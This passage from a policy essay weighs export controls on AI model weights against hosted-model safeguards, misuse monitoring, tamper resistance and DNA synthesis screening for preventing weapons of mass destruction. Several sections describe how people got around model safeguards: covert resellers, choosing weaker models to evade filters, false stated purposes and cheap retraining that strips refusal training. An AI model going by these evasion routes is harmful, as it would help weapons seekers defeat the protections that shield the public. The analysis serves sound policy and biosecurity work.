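These scores measure models' willingness to answer, not the danger they pose, because Marshall and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct. They also sent each prompt as a single message and did not try to get around the safeguards, as a determined weapons seeker would, so the high scores probably overstate how well the safeguards work. Developers can also obtain the prompts and might train their models to pass. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, Reflection reports a score of 64.6 percent on the risky prompts, the second best of 13 models, but the company was grading its own model.

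The results weaken the second premise behind weight controls, that a weapons seeker cannot get comparable help elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave a substantive answer to 95.2 percent of the risky prompts, and adding other models' answers raised the total only to 97.5 percent. Its answers may well be worse than a stronger model's, but if they aren't, a provider that refuses such prompts protects only its own reputation. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* likewise concludes that even the best safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are free.

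The fourth premise, that withholding a model's weights also withholds its help with weapons, depends on the developer. In July 2026, anyone could send the risky prompts to GPT-5.5 over a network and get a substantive answer to almost half of them. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 95 percent, so guarding its weights withholds much more help than guarding those of GPT-5.5.

Tech Against Terrorism tested models on a much wider range of violence in a 2026 pilot. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the responses gave assistance beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, they warned about the danger and then answered anyway, so treating warnings as a sign of safety would make the models seem much safer than they were.

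The testers also varied the stated reason for a request without changing its technical content. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent when the user gave a respectable one. Safeguards that depend so heavily on stated intent are weak because users can easily lie about it.

Claude ranked among the safest models in this test too, but so did Falcon 3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. An open-weight model can evidently have good refusal training, but outsiders can remove it. Two models that had been stripped of their safety training in this way complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The pilot's averages cover so many kinds of attack that they are weak evidence about weapons of mass destruction in particular.

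### Error rates of a nuclear filter

Developers rarely publish how often their weapons filters fail. One exception is the filter for nuclear conversations that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration and the Energy Department's laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency spent a year testing Claude and listed signs of a worrying conversation. Anthropic used the list to train the filter, which works in real time, much like an email spam filter.

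In a preliminary test, Anthropic found that the filter caught 94.8 percent of the questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent of the test prompts correctly. According to FedScoop, Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts for the test instead of using real conversations, to protect its customers' privacy.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence that the filter rarely flags harmless prompts. If misses were the only errors, the miss rate of 5.2 percent and overall error rate of 3.8 percent imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were dangerous (0.038 / 0.052 ≈ 0.73), leaving only about 80 harmless ones. A filter with a true false-alarm rate of 3 or 4 percent could, by luck, flag none of those 80.

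Even a low rate of false alarms matters on a real service, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on the subject and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones produces about 1,000 false alarms along with nine or ten real ones. An alarm is therefore a reason for a person to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the conversation is dangerous. Anthropic says early data suggest that the filter it uses works well on real conversations, but it has given no figures.

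The filter's miss rate of one in twenty gives weaker protection than it would if each attempt were independent, because someone who finds a wording that works can use it again. With independent attempts, the protection would be good, since only about one pair of dangerous questions in 370 would get through. The filter also covers the type of weapon for which advice matters least. Comparable miss and false-alarm rates do not seem to be public for filters on biological content, where advice probably matters most.

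### What monitoring found

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases without naming the researchers, their institutions or their countries. The company believes no other firm had published such evidence before. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic does not claim they intended harm.

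The first case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. That combination led Anthropic's staff to investigate. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Its operator had also arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities.

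In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. SecureBio's test helps explain the choice, since these two refused only 28.1 and 41.1 percent of the risky prompts, while most of Anthropic's larger models refused over 90 percent. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help. If so, the filters reduced the uplift even though they did not stop the researcher.

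The filters did much less in the other three cases. In one, a customer of a covert reseller used Claude Opus 5, a far stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with medical uses, and the filters barely impeded the work. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, not to stop experts from studying new molecules.

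These cases show that a provider can notice things an export official could not, since no goods crossed a border and the first warning came from the text of a grant application. CBS News points out that the disclosure was possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system that Anthropic oversees. If the same scientists had downloaded an open-weight model, Anthropic would have known nothing about them.

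The disclosure cannot show how much misuse Anthropic missed. The company found people who triggered a filter or disguised their location. A weapons seeker in a permitted country, with an ordinary account and a believable medical purpose, might have done neither. Some of the covert traffic also went through services with "zero data retention", meaning the provider keeps no messages to examine later. Anthropic did search 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, where it already had suspicions, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved a terrorist group, which could mean that none had tried or that none had been noticed.

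Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's selection of cases and its reading of the evidence. The company sells closed models, so it benefits when people believe models need a watchful provider. But it also volunteered the unflattering facts that its filters let three of the five cases through and that a banned operator quickly returned.

Monitoring can also come too late. The same report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for several missiles, including a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The company eventually banned the group, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

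### Access for vetted researchers

Anthropic concludes from these cases that filters cannot separate good from bad intentions in advanced biology, and that the only safe way to offer the most powerful biological capabilities is through trusted access programs. Marshall and colleagues recommend a similar division, in which models would withhold the most dangerous material from everyone except specially vetted safety testers, give sensitive but useful research information to verified scientists under their institutions' oversight, and answer everything else freely.

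Verification would probably work better against an amateur who claims to work at a made-up laboratory than against a scientist in a state program. The scientist has a real post and laboratory, usually has a plausible medical reason for the work, and may not know the program's purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. A provider would therefore have to judge the institution as well as the person. Marshall and colleagues add that users can share login details or fake an affiliation, and that verifying intent is much harder than verifying identity.

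Vetted access can also give defenders a head start. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so they could repair their systems before the general release. SecureBio calls this "an ad hoc success" because it depended on one company's decision rather than a lasting arrangement. A head start would help less in biology, where many defenses take years to build.

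### Data removal and tamper resistance

If safeguards in the weights could survive determined attack, losing the weights would matter much less. Ordinary refusal training is far from that robust, because removing it takes few resources.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how many steps of hostile retraining a model can withstand before the dangerous ability returns. Refusal training lasts for a few steps. TAR, which trains a model to withstand such attacks, lasted for hundreds on a model with 8 billion parameters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the best published result. Its models, which had about 7 billion parameters and were trained on data with dangerous biological documents removed, resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

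That is a large advance in steps but a small one in money. By the formula given earlier, this much retraining takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

which a single H100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could perform in about nine hours. Even if an attacker needed fifty times as much, renting the chip at an assumed $3 an hour would cost around $1,300. Retraining a frontier model would cost far more per step, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how tamper resistance changes with size.

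Data removal has other limits. *Deep Ignorance* found that its models could still use dangerous information when a user supplied it, so the method works best against people who don't know what to look for. Much of the relevant knowledge also has medical uses, and removing too much of it makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists. Still, data removal is the only one of these methods that leaves someone who steals the weights with a less capable model than the developer could have built.

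Falling costs weaken both methods. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, and that chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these trends cut the cost of a given result by a factor of about 4.2 each year, or 74 over three years. For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to break in three years, it would have to cost about $740,000 to break today, or about $27,000 if only chips improve.

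The cost of training an equivalent model from scratch also limits how much protection a safeguard can give, because nobody would spend more than that on breaking it. That cost is falling too. At the faster rate, a biological model that costs $10 million to train today would cost $100,000 in a little over three years. At the slower rate, that drop would take almost 14 years. Attackers also need less help from skilled engineers because AI coding agents can do more of the work.

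The faster rate may be too pessimistic, because it measures the cost of training a model to a given standard, and the cost of undoing a safeguard may not fall as fast. Algorithmic progress is also uneven. But even the slower rate is little reassurance while the best published safeguard costs so little to defeat. For now, data removal and tamper resistance may deter people with little money or patience, but a group that can pay for a laboratory could easily afford to defeat them.

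Dangerous abilities can also spread when someone trains a new model on a closed model's answers. Anthropic reports from its own research that filters on the closed model may not prevent this. It found that the new model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over, and that the new model does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic gives no figures for this and has a strong commercial interest in stopping imitators. If it is right, even perfect security for the weights would not fully prevent the model's abilities from spreading.

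### The case for keeping the weights with the provider

The best argument for protecting weights is that the most effective safeguards are in the service, and they work only while the provider holds the weights. Someone who steals a copy, or receives one without supervision, can run it without filters or anyone investigating misuse. A developer could quickly lose the benefit of years spent improving its monitoring.

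In the earlier invented example, the group's chance of success was 4 percent with the best free model and 5 percent with the controlled weights. If good safeguards make a hosted account less useful than the free model, the group will use the free model instead, and keeping the weights from it lowers its chance by one percentage point. If the account has no safeguards, securing the weights achieves nothing, so each measure works only if the other is in place. Together they can lower the group's chance by at most that one point, because the free model is still available.

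This argument concerns who holds the weights, not which country they are in, so a duty to secure weights suits different cases than an export license does.

| What happens | Do the service safeguards survive? | Would a duty to secure the weights help? | Would an export license help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from the developer at home | No | Yes, if the security is good enough | No |
| Theft from a data center abroad | No | Yes, if the law reaches the operator | Yes, if it sets security conditions |
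| Copy sent to a customer abroad | Only if the customer keeps them running | Only against later theft | Yes |
| Copy given to a customer at home | Only if the customer keeps them running | Only against later theft | No |
| Foreign user with a hosted account | Yes | Yes, by keeping the weights in place | Not for this purpose |
| Publication | No | No | Not under the usual exemption |

The risk of theft is the clearest reason to legally require developers to secure their models. The 2025 US export control entry attached security conditions to weights stored abroad, but weights stolen from a server in California could do just as much damage. Developers already have a commercial reason to guard their models, but they bear only part of the loss from a theft. The victims of a weapon would bear the rest, so developers will probably spend less on security than the public interest requires. This is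 the usual justification for a legal duty, and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act provides a precedent. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the infrastructure they run on. A legal duty cannot guarantee security, and RAND doubted that any developer could soon protect its models against the best intelligence services.

A license is more useful when a developer wants to hand over a copy. Some foreign governments and companies prefer to run a model on their own computers, and no security rule prevents the developer from agreeing. Before the transfer, officials could ask whether the recipient can protect the weights and will keep the filters and monitoring running. A careless domestic customer poses the same danger, so this argument supports a rule for everyone who receives a copy better than it supports a rule for exports alone. One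 reason to treat exports differently is that a government can inspect and punish a domestic company that switches off the filters, but may have no power over a foreign one after the transfer.

The argument does not support requiring a license for hosted access, because the safeguards stay in place when a foreigner uses a model on the provider's computers. If anything, it is a reason to prefer hosted access to sending copies abroad. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off users who had never held the weights. The argument also does not support requiring a license for every foreign employee. An employee of any nationality who has access to the weights could steal them, so a developer should limit and record that access for all staff.

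Publication is the most awkward case for those who defend weight controls on these grounds. Publishing a model's weights removes every service safeguard at once, for every weapons seeker in the world, and neither a security duty nor the usual kind of export license prevents this. If a model is dangerous enough that the law should require its developer to protect it from theft, it is hard to see why the developer should be free to post it online. Anyone who supports the security duty but would leave publication unrestricted has to show that open-weight models will stay below the dangerous level, which is difficult because they are only a short time behind closed models.

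## Four kinds of weapons seeker and which barrier stops each

Weight controls, end-use controls and safeguards are all meant to keep a weapons seeker from getting help from an AI model. Governments can also control the materials a seeker needs with or without AI. The fifth premise, that no cheaper barrier does as much as a weight control, therefore has to be true of physical barriers too. Whether it is depends heavily on who wants the weapon, because a check that stops a student working alone may not stop a government.

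### The 2026 rules on synthetic DNA

The physical barrier to biological weapons has been weaker than the barriers to nuclear and chemical ones. But someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, and laboratories often order it from specialist companies. Private developers wrote the first software for checking such orders in the mid-2000s, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, and the US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

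On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.

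The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A new machine may run only jobs that an approved screening program has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its main weakness is that private laboratories, companies and individuals that take no federal money may still buy from anyone. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may find it simpler to screen them all, but NTI notes that those who sell only to private customers have little reason to bear the cost. A later president could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties.

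*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three American experts who welcome the policy with reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that the minimum length leaves a gap that a buyer could exploit by splitting orders among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy applies only in the United States, leaves older benchtop machines in use, and doesn't address ways of altering organisms that don't require newly made DNA.

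Two bills in Congress would extend screening to every supplier. The idea has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter backing it in June 2026. AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that another industry would operate, but leaders of American DNA companies, which would have to do the work, also signed. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that records would let investigators trace a threat that got past the first check, even if no single order looked worrying. This partly answers Esvelt.

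Foreign suppliers are harder to reach. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that suppliers elsewhere might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Wide adoption is still far off. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, aims for more than 80 percent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

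### Why screening works whichever model the buyer used

A DNA supplier checks the order and the buyer in the same way whether the buyer planned the work with stolen weights, a free model, an account on a hosted model or a textbook.

Let *s* be the chance that screening stops a group that would otherwise have succeeded. Screening then lowers the group's chance of completing a weapon from *p* to (1 − *s*) × *p* if it has the controlled weights, and from *b* to (1 − *s*) × *b* if it has only the next best help. In the earlier invented example, the group had a 5 percent chance with the controlled weights and a 4 percent chance with the best free model, so a weight control that worked four times in five lowered its chance from 5 to 4.2 percent. Screening that works half the time would lower it from 5 to 2.5 percent alone, or to 2.1 percent combined with the weight control. With screening in place,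 the weight control therefore lowers the group's chance by 0.4 of a percentage point instead of 0.8.

The difference is greater for a group that could never have obtained the closed weights. Screening cuts its chance from 4 percent to 2 percent, while a weight control doesn't change it.

These figures assume that the group must order DNA from a supplier that screens orders. If it can take an organism from nature or make its own DNA, *s* is zero. Screening is also not fully independent of AI. A 2025 study found that some AI-redesigned sequences could evade screening software in computer tests, though screening companies released fixes before publication, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. RAND's Steph Guerra, speaking on a RAND podcast in 2026, treats help with evading such controls as a separate category of risk, alongside help with making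 known weapons and the design of new ones.

### A lone novice

A novice working alone has a motive but lacks almost everything else needed to make a weapon. AI helps most with the planning. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) claims that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier model. But the novice still has to carry out the plan, and the 2025 laboratory trial found that AI's benefit in physical work was much smaller and uncertain.

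Export controls on weights change almost nothing for a novice, who couldn't buy or steal closed weights anyway. End-use controls do little more, because nobody has been told what the novice intends. Safeguards on hosted models work much better against novices, who tend to ask directly and can't easily disguise a dangerous question as routine research. A novice whose request is blocked can still download a free model, although running the strongest ones requires renting chips.

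Physical barriers should work best against lone novices, since someone with no laboratory, employer or research record has to buy from strangers and will look odd to any supplier who checks. Yet the November 2026 policy applies to university scientists with federal grants and not to private individuals, who avoid screening whenever a supplier chooses not to screen. One of the pending bills would close that gap, which would probably hinder more lone novices than any control on weights.

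### An organized group with scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the best historical case of a private group that seriously tried to make weapons of mass destruction. By the early 1990s it had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars in assets, and followers with graduate training in chemistry and biology. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult tried several times to spread biological agents, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. It had more success with chemical weapons, making a nerve agent and using it in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, that killed more than 20 people and injured thousands. Aum also planned a factory to produce the agent by the ton, but it never worked as intended. The cult's nuclear efforts went no further than buying a remote sheep station in Australia,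 apparently to look for uranium.

These results match the usual ranking of obstacles. With the same leader and the same money, Aum failed at biological weapons, had limited success with chemical weapons and achieved nothing with nuclear weapons. But this is only one case, and Aum may simply have had better chemists than biologists. CNAS (2024) argues more broadly that terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks but had limited success because such weapons are so complex to build and use.

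A group like Aum might gain more from AI than a novice. Aum's scientists had equipment and time, but they mostly lacked someone to tell them what they were doing wrong. They could have asked a model precise questions and tested its answers. A model would have helped less with the cult's other problems, which included impatience and a leader whom few dared to contradict.

Aum could conceivably have obtained closed weights. It recruited inside companies and the armed forces, and its members broke into a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries site in search of weapons documents. An American export license requirement would not have prevented such a theft in Japan. Under the 2025 rule, a Japanese company that met the security conditions could have held the weights without a license, so those conditions would have been the barrier. A modern Aum would have little need to steal a closed model if a freely available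 one could answer its chemists' questions.

End-use controls might have done more. The cult bought chemicals and equipment through companies it had set up, and in the summer of 1994 neighbors complained of fumes from its compound. By the end of that year police had found chemical traces of nerve agent production nearby, but they did not raid the compound until after the subway attack, months later. A warning to suppliers could have stopped further purchases, and today a warning to an AI provider could get an account closed.

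Safeguards would have hindered Aum but not stopped it. Its chemists could have given legitimate-sounding reasons for many of their questions, but months of related requests from one group might have prompted an investigation. Among physical barriers, DNA screening would have been irrelevant because Aum worked with naturally occurring bacteria. Controls on chemicals could have mattered a good deal, but Japan was slow to use them. Its parliament did not ban private production and possession of the nerve agent until April 1995.

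### A sanctioned state

North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and CNAS reports that the US State Department is concerned about possible biological weapons capabilities in North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. A government in North Korea's position has laboratories, trained staff and years to work, but it cannot freely consult foreign experts or openly buy equipment. AI could provide some of the advice those experts would give, but the government would still need the equipment.

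Sanctions already forbid American companies to supply North Korea, so a license requirement on weights adds no further barrier to a direct sale. North Korea is more likely to steal the weights. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and North Koreans using false identities have obtained remote jobs at foreign technology companies. A state that can do this has a fair chance of stealing weights from an AI developer with ordinary commercial security. An export license would lower that chance only through security conditions on copies held abroad.

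End-use controls and safeguards can make hosted access unreliable. North Korea would have to use front companies or resellers, and providers could close any of those accounts without warning, which would be a real inconvenience for a program lasting years. A provider might also learn from the questions what the program is working on. The government would therefore probably prefer to run a model on its own computers, and open-weight models let it do so without stealing the weights.

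The physical barriers vary in strength. Control of fissile material still hinders a sanctioned state that has none, but not one that makes its own. Screening DNA orders is a weak barrier to any government that can isolate organisms or buy synthesis machines from suppliers who don't vet buyers.

### A rival state with frontier AI

China already has nearly everything a model's advice could supply. It has had nuclear weapons since 1964, it has a large biotechnology industry, and its companies train models that are only months behind the best American ones. The government can presumably order a domestic developer to provide a version without safeguards, and it can alter published models itself.

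None of the three AI barriers would do much to keep China from making a weapon of mass destruction. An export control on American model weights might deny its scientists a somewhat better model for a few months. American end-use rules generally don't bind a Chinese provider serving a Chinese laboratory, and American safeguards apply only when the laboratory uses an American service. Physical controls are also weak, because Chinese industry makes most of the relevant materials and equipment.

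In the other three cases, China matters mainly as a supplier. A novice, a cult or a sanctioned government can download Chinese open-weight models and may be able to buy DNA from suppliers that American rules don't cover. Giving Beijing a reason to tighten model release and DNA screening would therefore do more against terrorism than treating it only as a buyer to exclude. RAND finds that several of its proposed defenses lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

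### The four cases side by side

| | Lone novice | Group with scientists | Sanctioned state | Rival with frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it lacks | Skill, materials and the judgment to spot bad advice | Experience with the weapon; production at scale | Foreign experts, some equipment, sometimes fissile material | Little that advice could supply |
| Does AI supply it? | Partly: better plans, less help with laboratory work | Much of the advice, because trained people can test the answers | Some expertise, no equipment | Yes, but its own models already do |
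| Weight control | Almost no effect: the novice would use a free model anyway | Small: matters if a customer or insider would pass on a copy | Small: doesn't stop theft, but can set security terms abroad | Almost no effect: comparable models exist at home |
| End-use control | Small: nobody knows the purpose | Moderate: purchases leave traces, if someone connects them | Moderate: closes front companies once discovered | Almost no effect: domestic providers are outside American law |
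| Model-level safeguards | Strong on some hosted services, absent from altered free models | Moderate: experts can give a believable purpose | Small: it can run a free or stolen model instead | Almost no effect: the state controls its own models |
| Physical barriers | Strong where suppliers screen every buyer | Moderate: restricts precursors, but not organisms from nature | Strong if it lacks fissile material, weak in biology | Weak: domestic industry supplies most needs |

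The first disputed entry is how much AI helps a novice. If Brent and McKelvey are right that the need for hands-on skill offers little protection, the case for filters and DNA screening becomes much stronger, but the case for weight controls hardly changes. The novice's best model is a free one whether or not they are right.

Experts also disagree about how much AI adds for trained scientists. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written for War on the Rocks by a researcher in AI-assisted bioengineering, criticizes biologists such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy as too dismissive of the danger, and is equally critical of those who expect AI to invent a civilization-ending virus. It argues that AI tools already surpass experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. It also argues that these tools cannot invent a virus from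 nothing, and that nobody can manufacture one without vital parts of the biological supply chain.

This middle view supports physical controls against a group like Aum more than it supports controls on frontier weights, since many of the design tools are small and openly published. If this view is right, the entry for what AI supplies to a group understates the danger, because better design tools would help with more than troubleshooting.

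There is even less agreement on whether states want these weapons. CNAS argued in 2024 that biological weapons are too unwieldy and imprecise for states to use on a large scale in the near term. AI might weaken that argument if it made the weapons more predictable, but nobody has shown that it will. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 officials and experts faced a pandemic from an AI-generated virus while several states and private groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Such exercises can show how a government would cope, but the organizers wrote the race into the scenario, so it isn't evidence that states would join one.

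### RAND's nine measures

RAND's August 2026 report, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, starts from the assumption that someone can get around any single defense. It therefore combines nine, which RAND groups by what they do:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools. They include safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems.
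- One expands the screening of products and customers for the biological materials that a weapon requires.
- Two detect misuse, through real-time monitoring of how people use AI models and through the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.
- Three deter attacks through early warning, attribution (finding out who was responsible) and rapid response to outbreaks.

RAND's summary of the nine does not mention export licenses for model weights. Their absence is weak evidence against them, since the strategy covers only the worst biological cases. Guerra's team concentrated on events at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. An attack on the scale of Aum's would fall far below that threshold, as would a biological attack that killed thousands.

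Sharing warning signs is the best measure against an organized group. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarizes the report's findings, a weapons seeker may question several models, approach several DNA companies and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company sees something ambiguous, and only someone who sees all of it would recognize a pattern. Japanese authorities faced a simpler version of this problem in 1994. But a shared system would also collect a lot of information about innocent scientists, who might reasonably object.

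RAND distinguishes between seekers a government can block and those it mostly has to deter. A lone individual may fail if screening or safeguards cut off materials and information. Access controls may not stop a well-funded group or a state, so the government has to persuade it that an attack would cost too much, achieve too little or be traced back to it. The table partly supports this distinction. Safeguards and, in biology, physical barriers do less against either kind of state than against a novice or a group, but end-use controls do most in the two middle cases. The distinction is also a reason not to aim weight controls mainly at states, since withholding an item is least effective against the seekers with the most ways to replace it.

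### Deterrence by resilience

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, goes further, arguing that deterrence by denial and by punishment are both increasingly insufficient as biological capabilities spread. Resilience is meant to lower an adversary's confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. If a country can detect an outbreak early, identify its source and treat people quickly, another state has less to gain from causing one.

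Their proposals still include preventive measures, such as mandatory DNA screening, federal rules for AI models above set thresholds of compute and biological capability, and safety tests before release. But unlike export controls on weights, which assume that the government can keep a capability scarce, they emphasize resilience for when it can't.

The idea that resilience deters attacks fits states best, because a government usually wants something from a weapon besides deaths. It fits Aum poorly, because a cult that expects the end of the world may not care whether hospitals are ready. A lone attacker might be satisfied with a small outbreak. In those cases, resilience would still save lives by limiting the damage rather than preventing the attempt.

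Punishment depends on attribution, which has always been difficult in biology. Hindustan Times describes a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk that killed dozens of people and that officials blamed on contaminated meat. Investigators later mapped the cases and found they lay along a line downwind from a military plant. Even when the evidence is good, punishing North Korea or China is riskier because both have nuclear weapons.

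Resilience measures such as outbreak monitoring, vaccine research and hospital capacity cost far more public money than an office that reviews export licenses, but they also help in natural pandemics, which will come whether or not anyone builds a weapon. An export control on model weights has no comparable benefit if no weapons seeker ever tries to get the weights. Gronvall also argues for prioritizing resilience and regards DNA screening as only one tool among many.

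### A state with scientists but no frontier model

The case against weight controls is weakest for a state that has good scientists and laboratories but no frontier model of its own. Its scientists can recognize a model's wrong answers and test the right ones in the laboratory. It has strong reasons to want the weights, because questions sent to a foreign provider might expose a secret program. With them, it could retrain the model on its own data and run it at a guarded site. The first and fourth premises are therefore stronger here than in the other cases.

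How much time the weights would save depends on how much of the program a model can speed up. Let *C* be the length of the program in months with the controlled model and *F* its length with the best free model. Let *L* be the number of months until a free model is as good as the controlled one. Without the weights, the state works at the slower pace for *L* months and then switches to the faster one. If the work that AI speeds up is spread evenly through the program, the loss is

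*L* × (1 − *C* / *F*) months.

Suppose a weapons program would take 60 months without AI, and a model can speed up 40 percent of the work, such as design and the analysis of results. The remaining construction, production and testing take as long as before. If the free model doubles the speed of the 40 percent, the program takes 48 months. If the controlled model triples it, the program takes 44 months. With a lag of eight months, the longer of the government estimates for general ability, withholding the weights delays the state by 8 × (1 − 44/48) months, or about 20 days.

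Different assumptions give a more worrying answer. Suppose automated laboratories let AI speed up 80 percent of the work, and the controlled model makes this part ten times as fast while the free one only doubles its speed. The program then takes about 17 months with the controlled model and 36 with the free one. An eight-month lag delays the state by a little over four months, and a two-year lag by about 13 months.

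All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the dispute is about. The skeptics' case is strong as long as most of a weapons program is slow physical work and free models are only a short time behind closed ones. It would be weaker if AI could run most of the laboratory work and closed developers kept their best models out of reach for years. The formula fails if the program depends on one problem that no free model can solve, such as making a warhead small enough for a missile, because the delay could then be nearly as long as the whole lag.

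Even a delay of 13 months supports requiring an export license only if the license is what prevents the transfer. This condition excludes theft from a developer's own servers and open purchases by a sanctioned state. The remaining case is a state under no sanctions that runs a secret weapons program and asks for a copy of the weights to install in, say, a national research center. The developer has no reason to refuse, and the end-use rules don't require a license because the developer doesn't know about the weapons work.

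A license requirement would help here because officials would see the request and might know from intelligence what the developer does not. They could also stop the sale with an "is informed" letter, but only if they heard about it in time. Requiring developers to notify the government before sending frontier weights abroad would solve that problem and be less burdensome than a general license requirement, since most transfers could go ahead without an official decision. Neither requirement would work if the government knew as little about the weapons program as the developer did.
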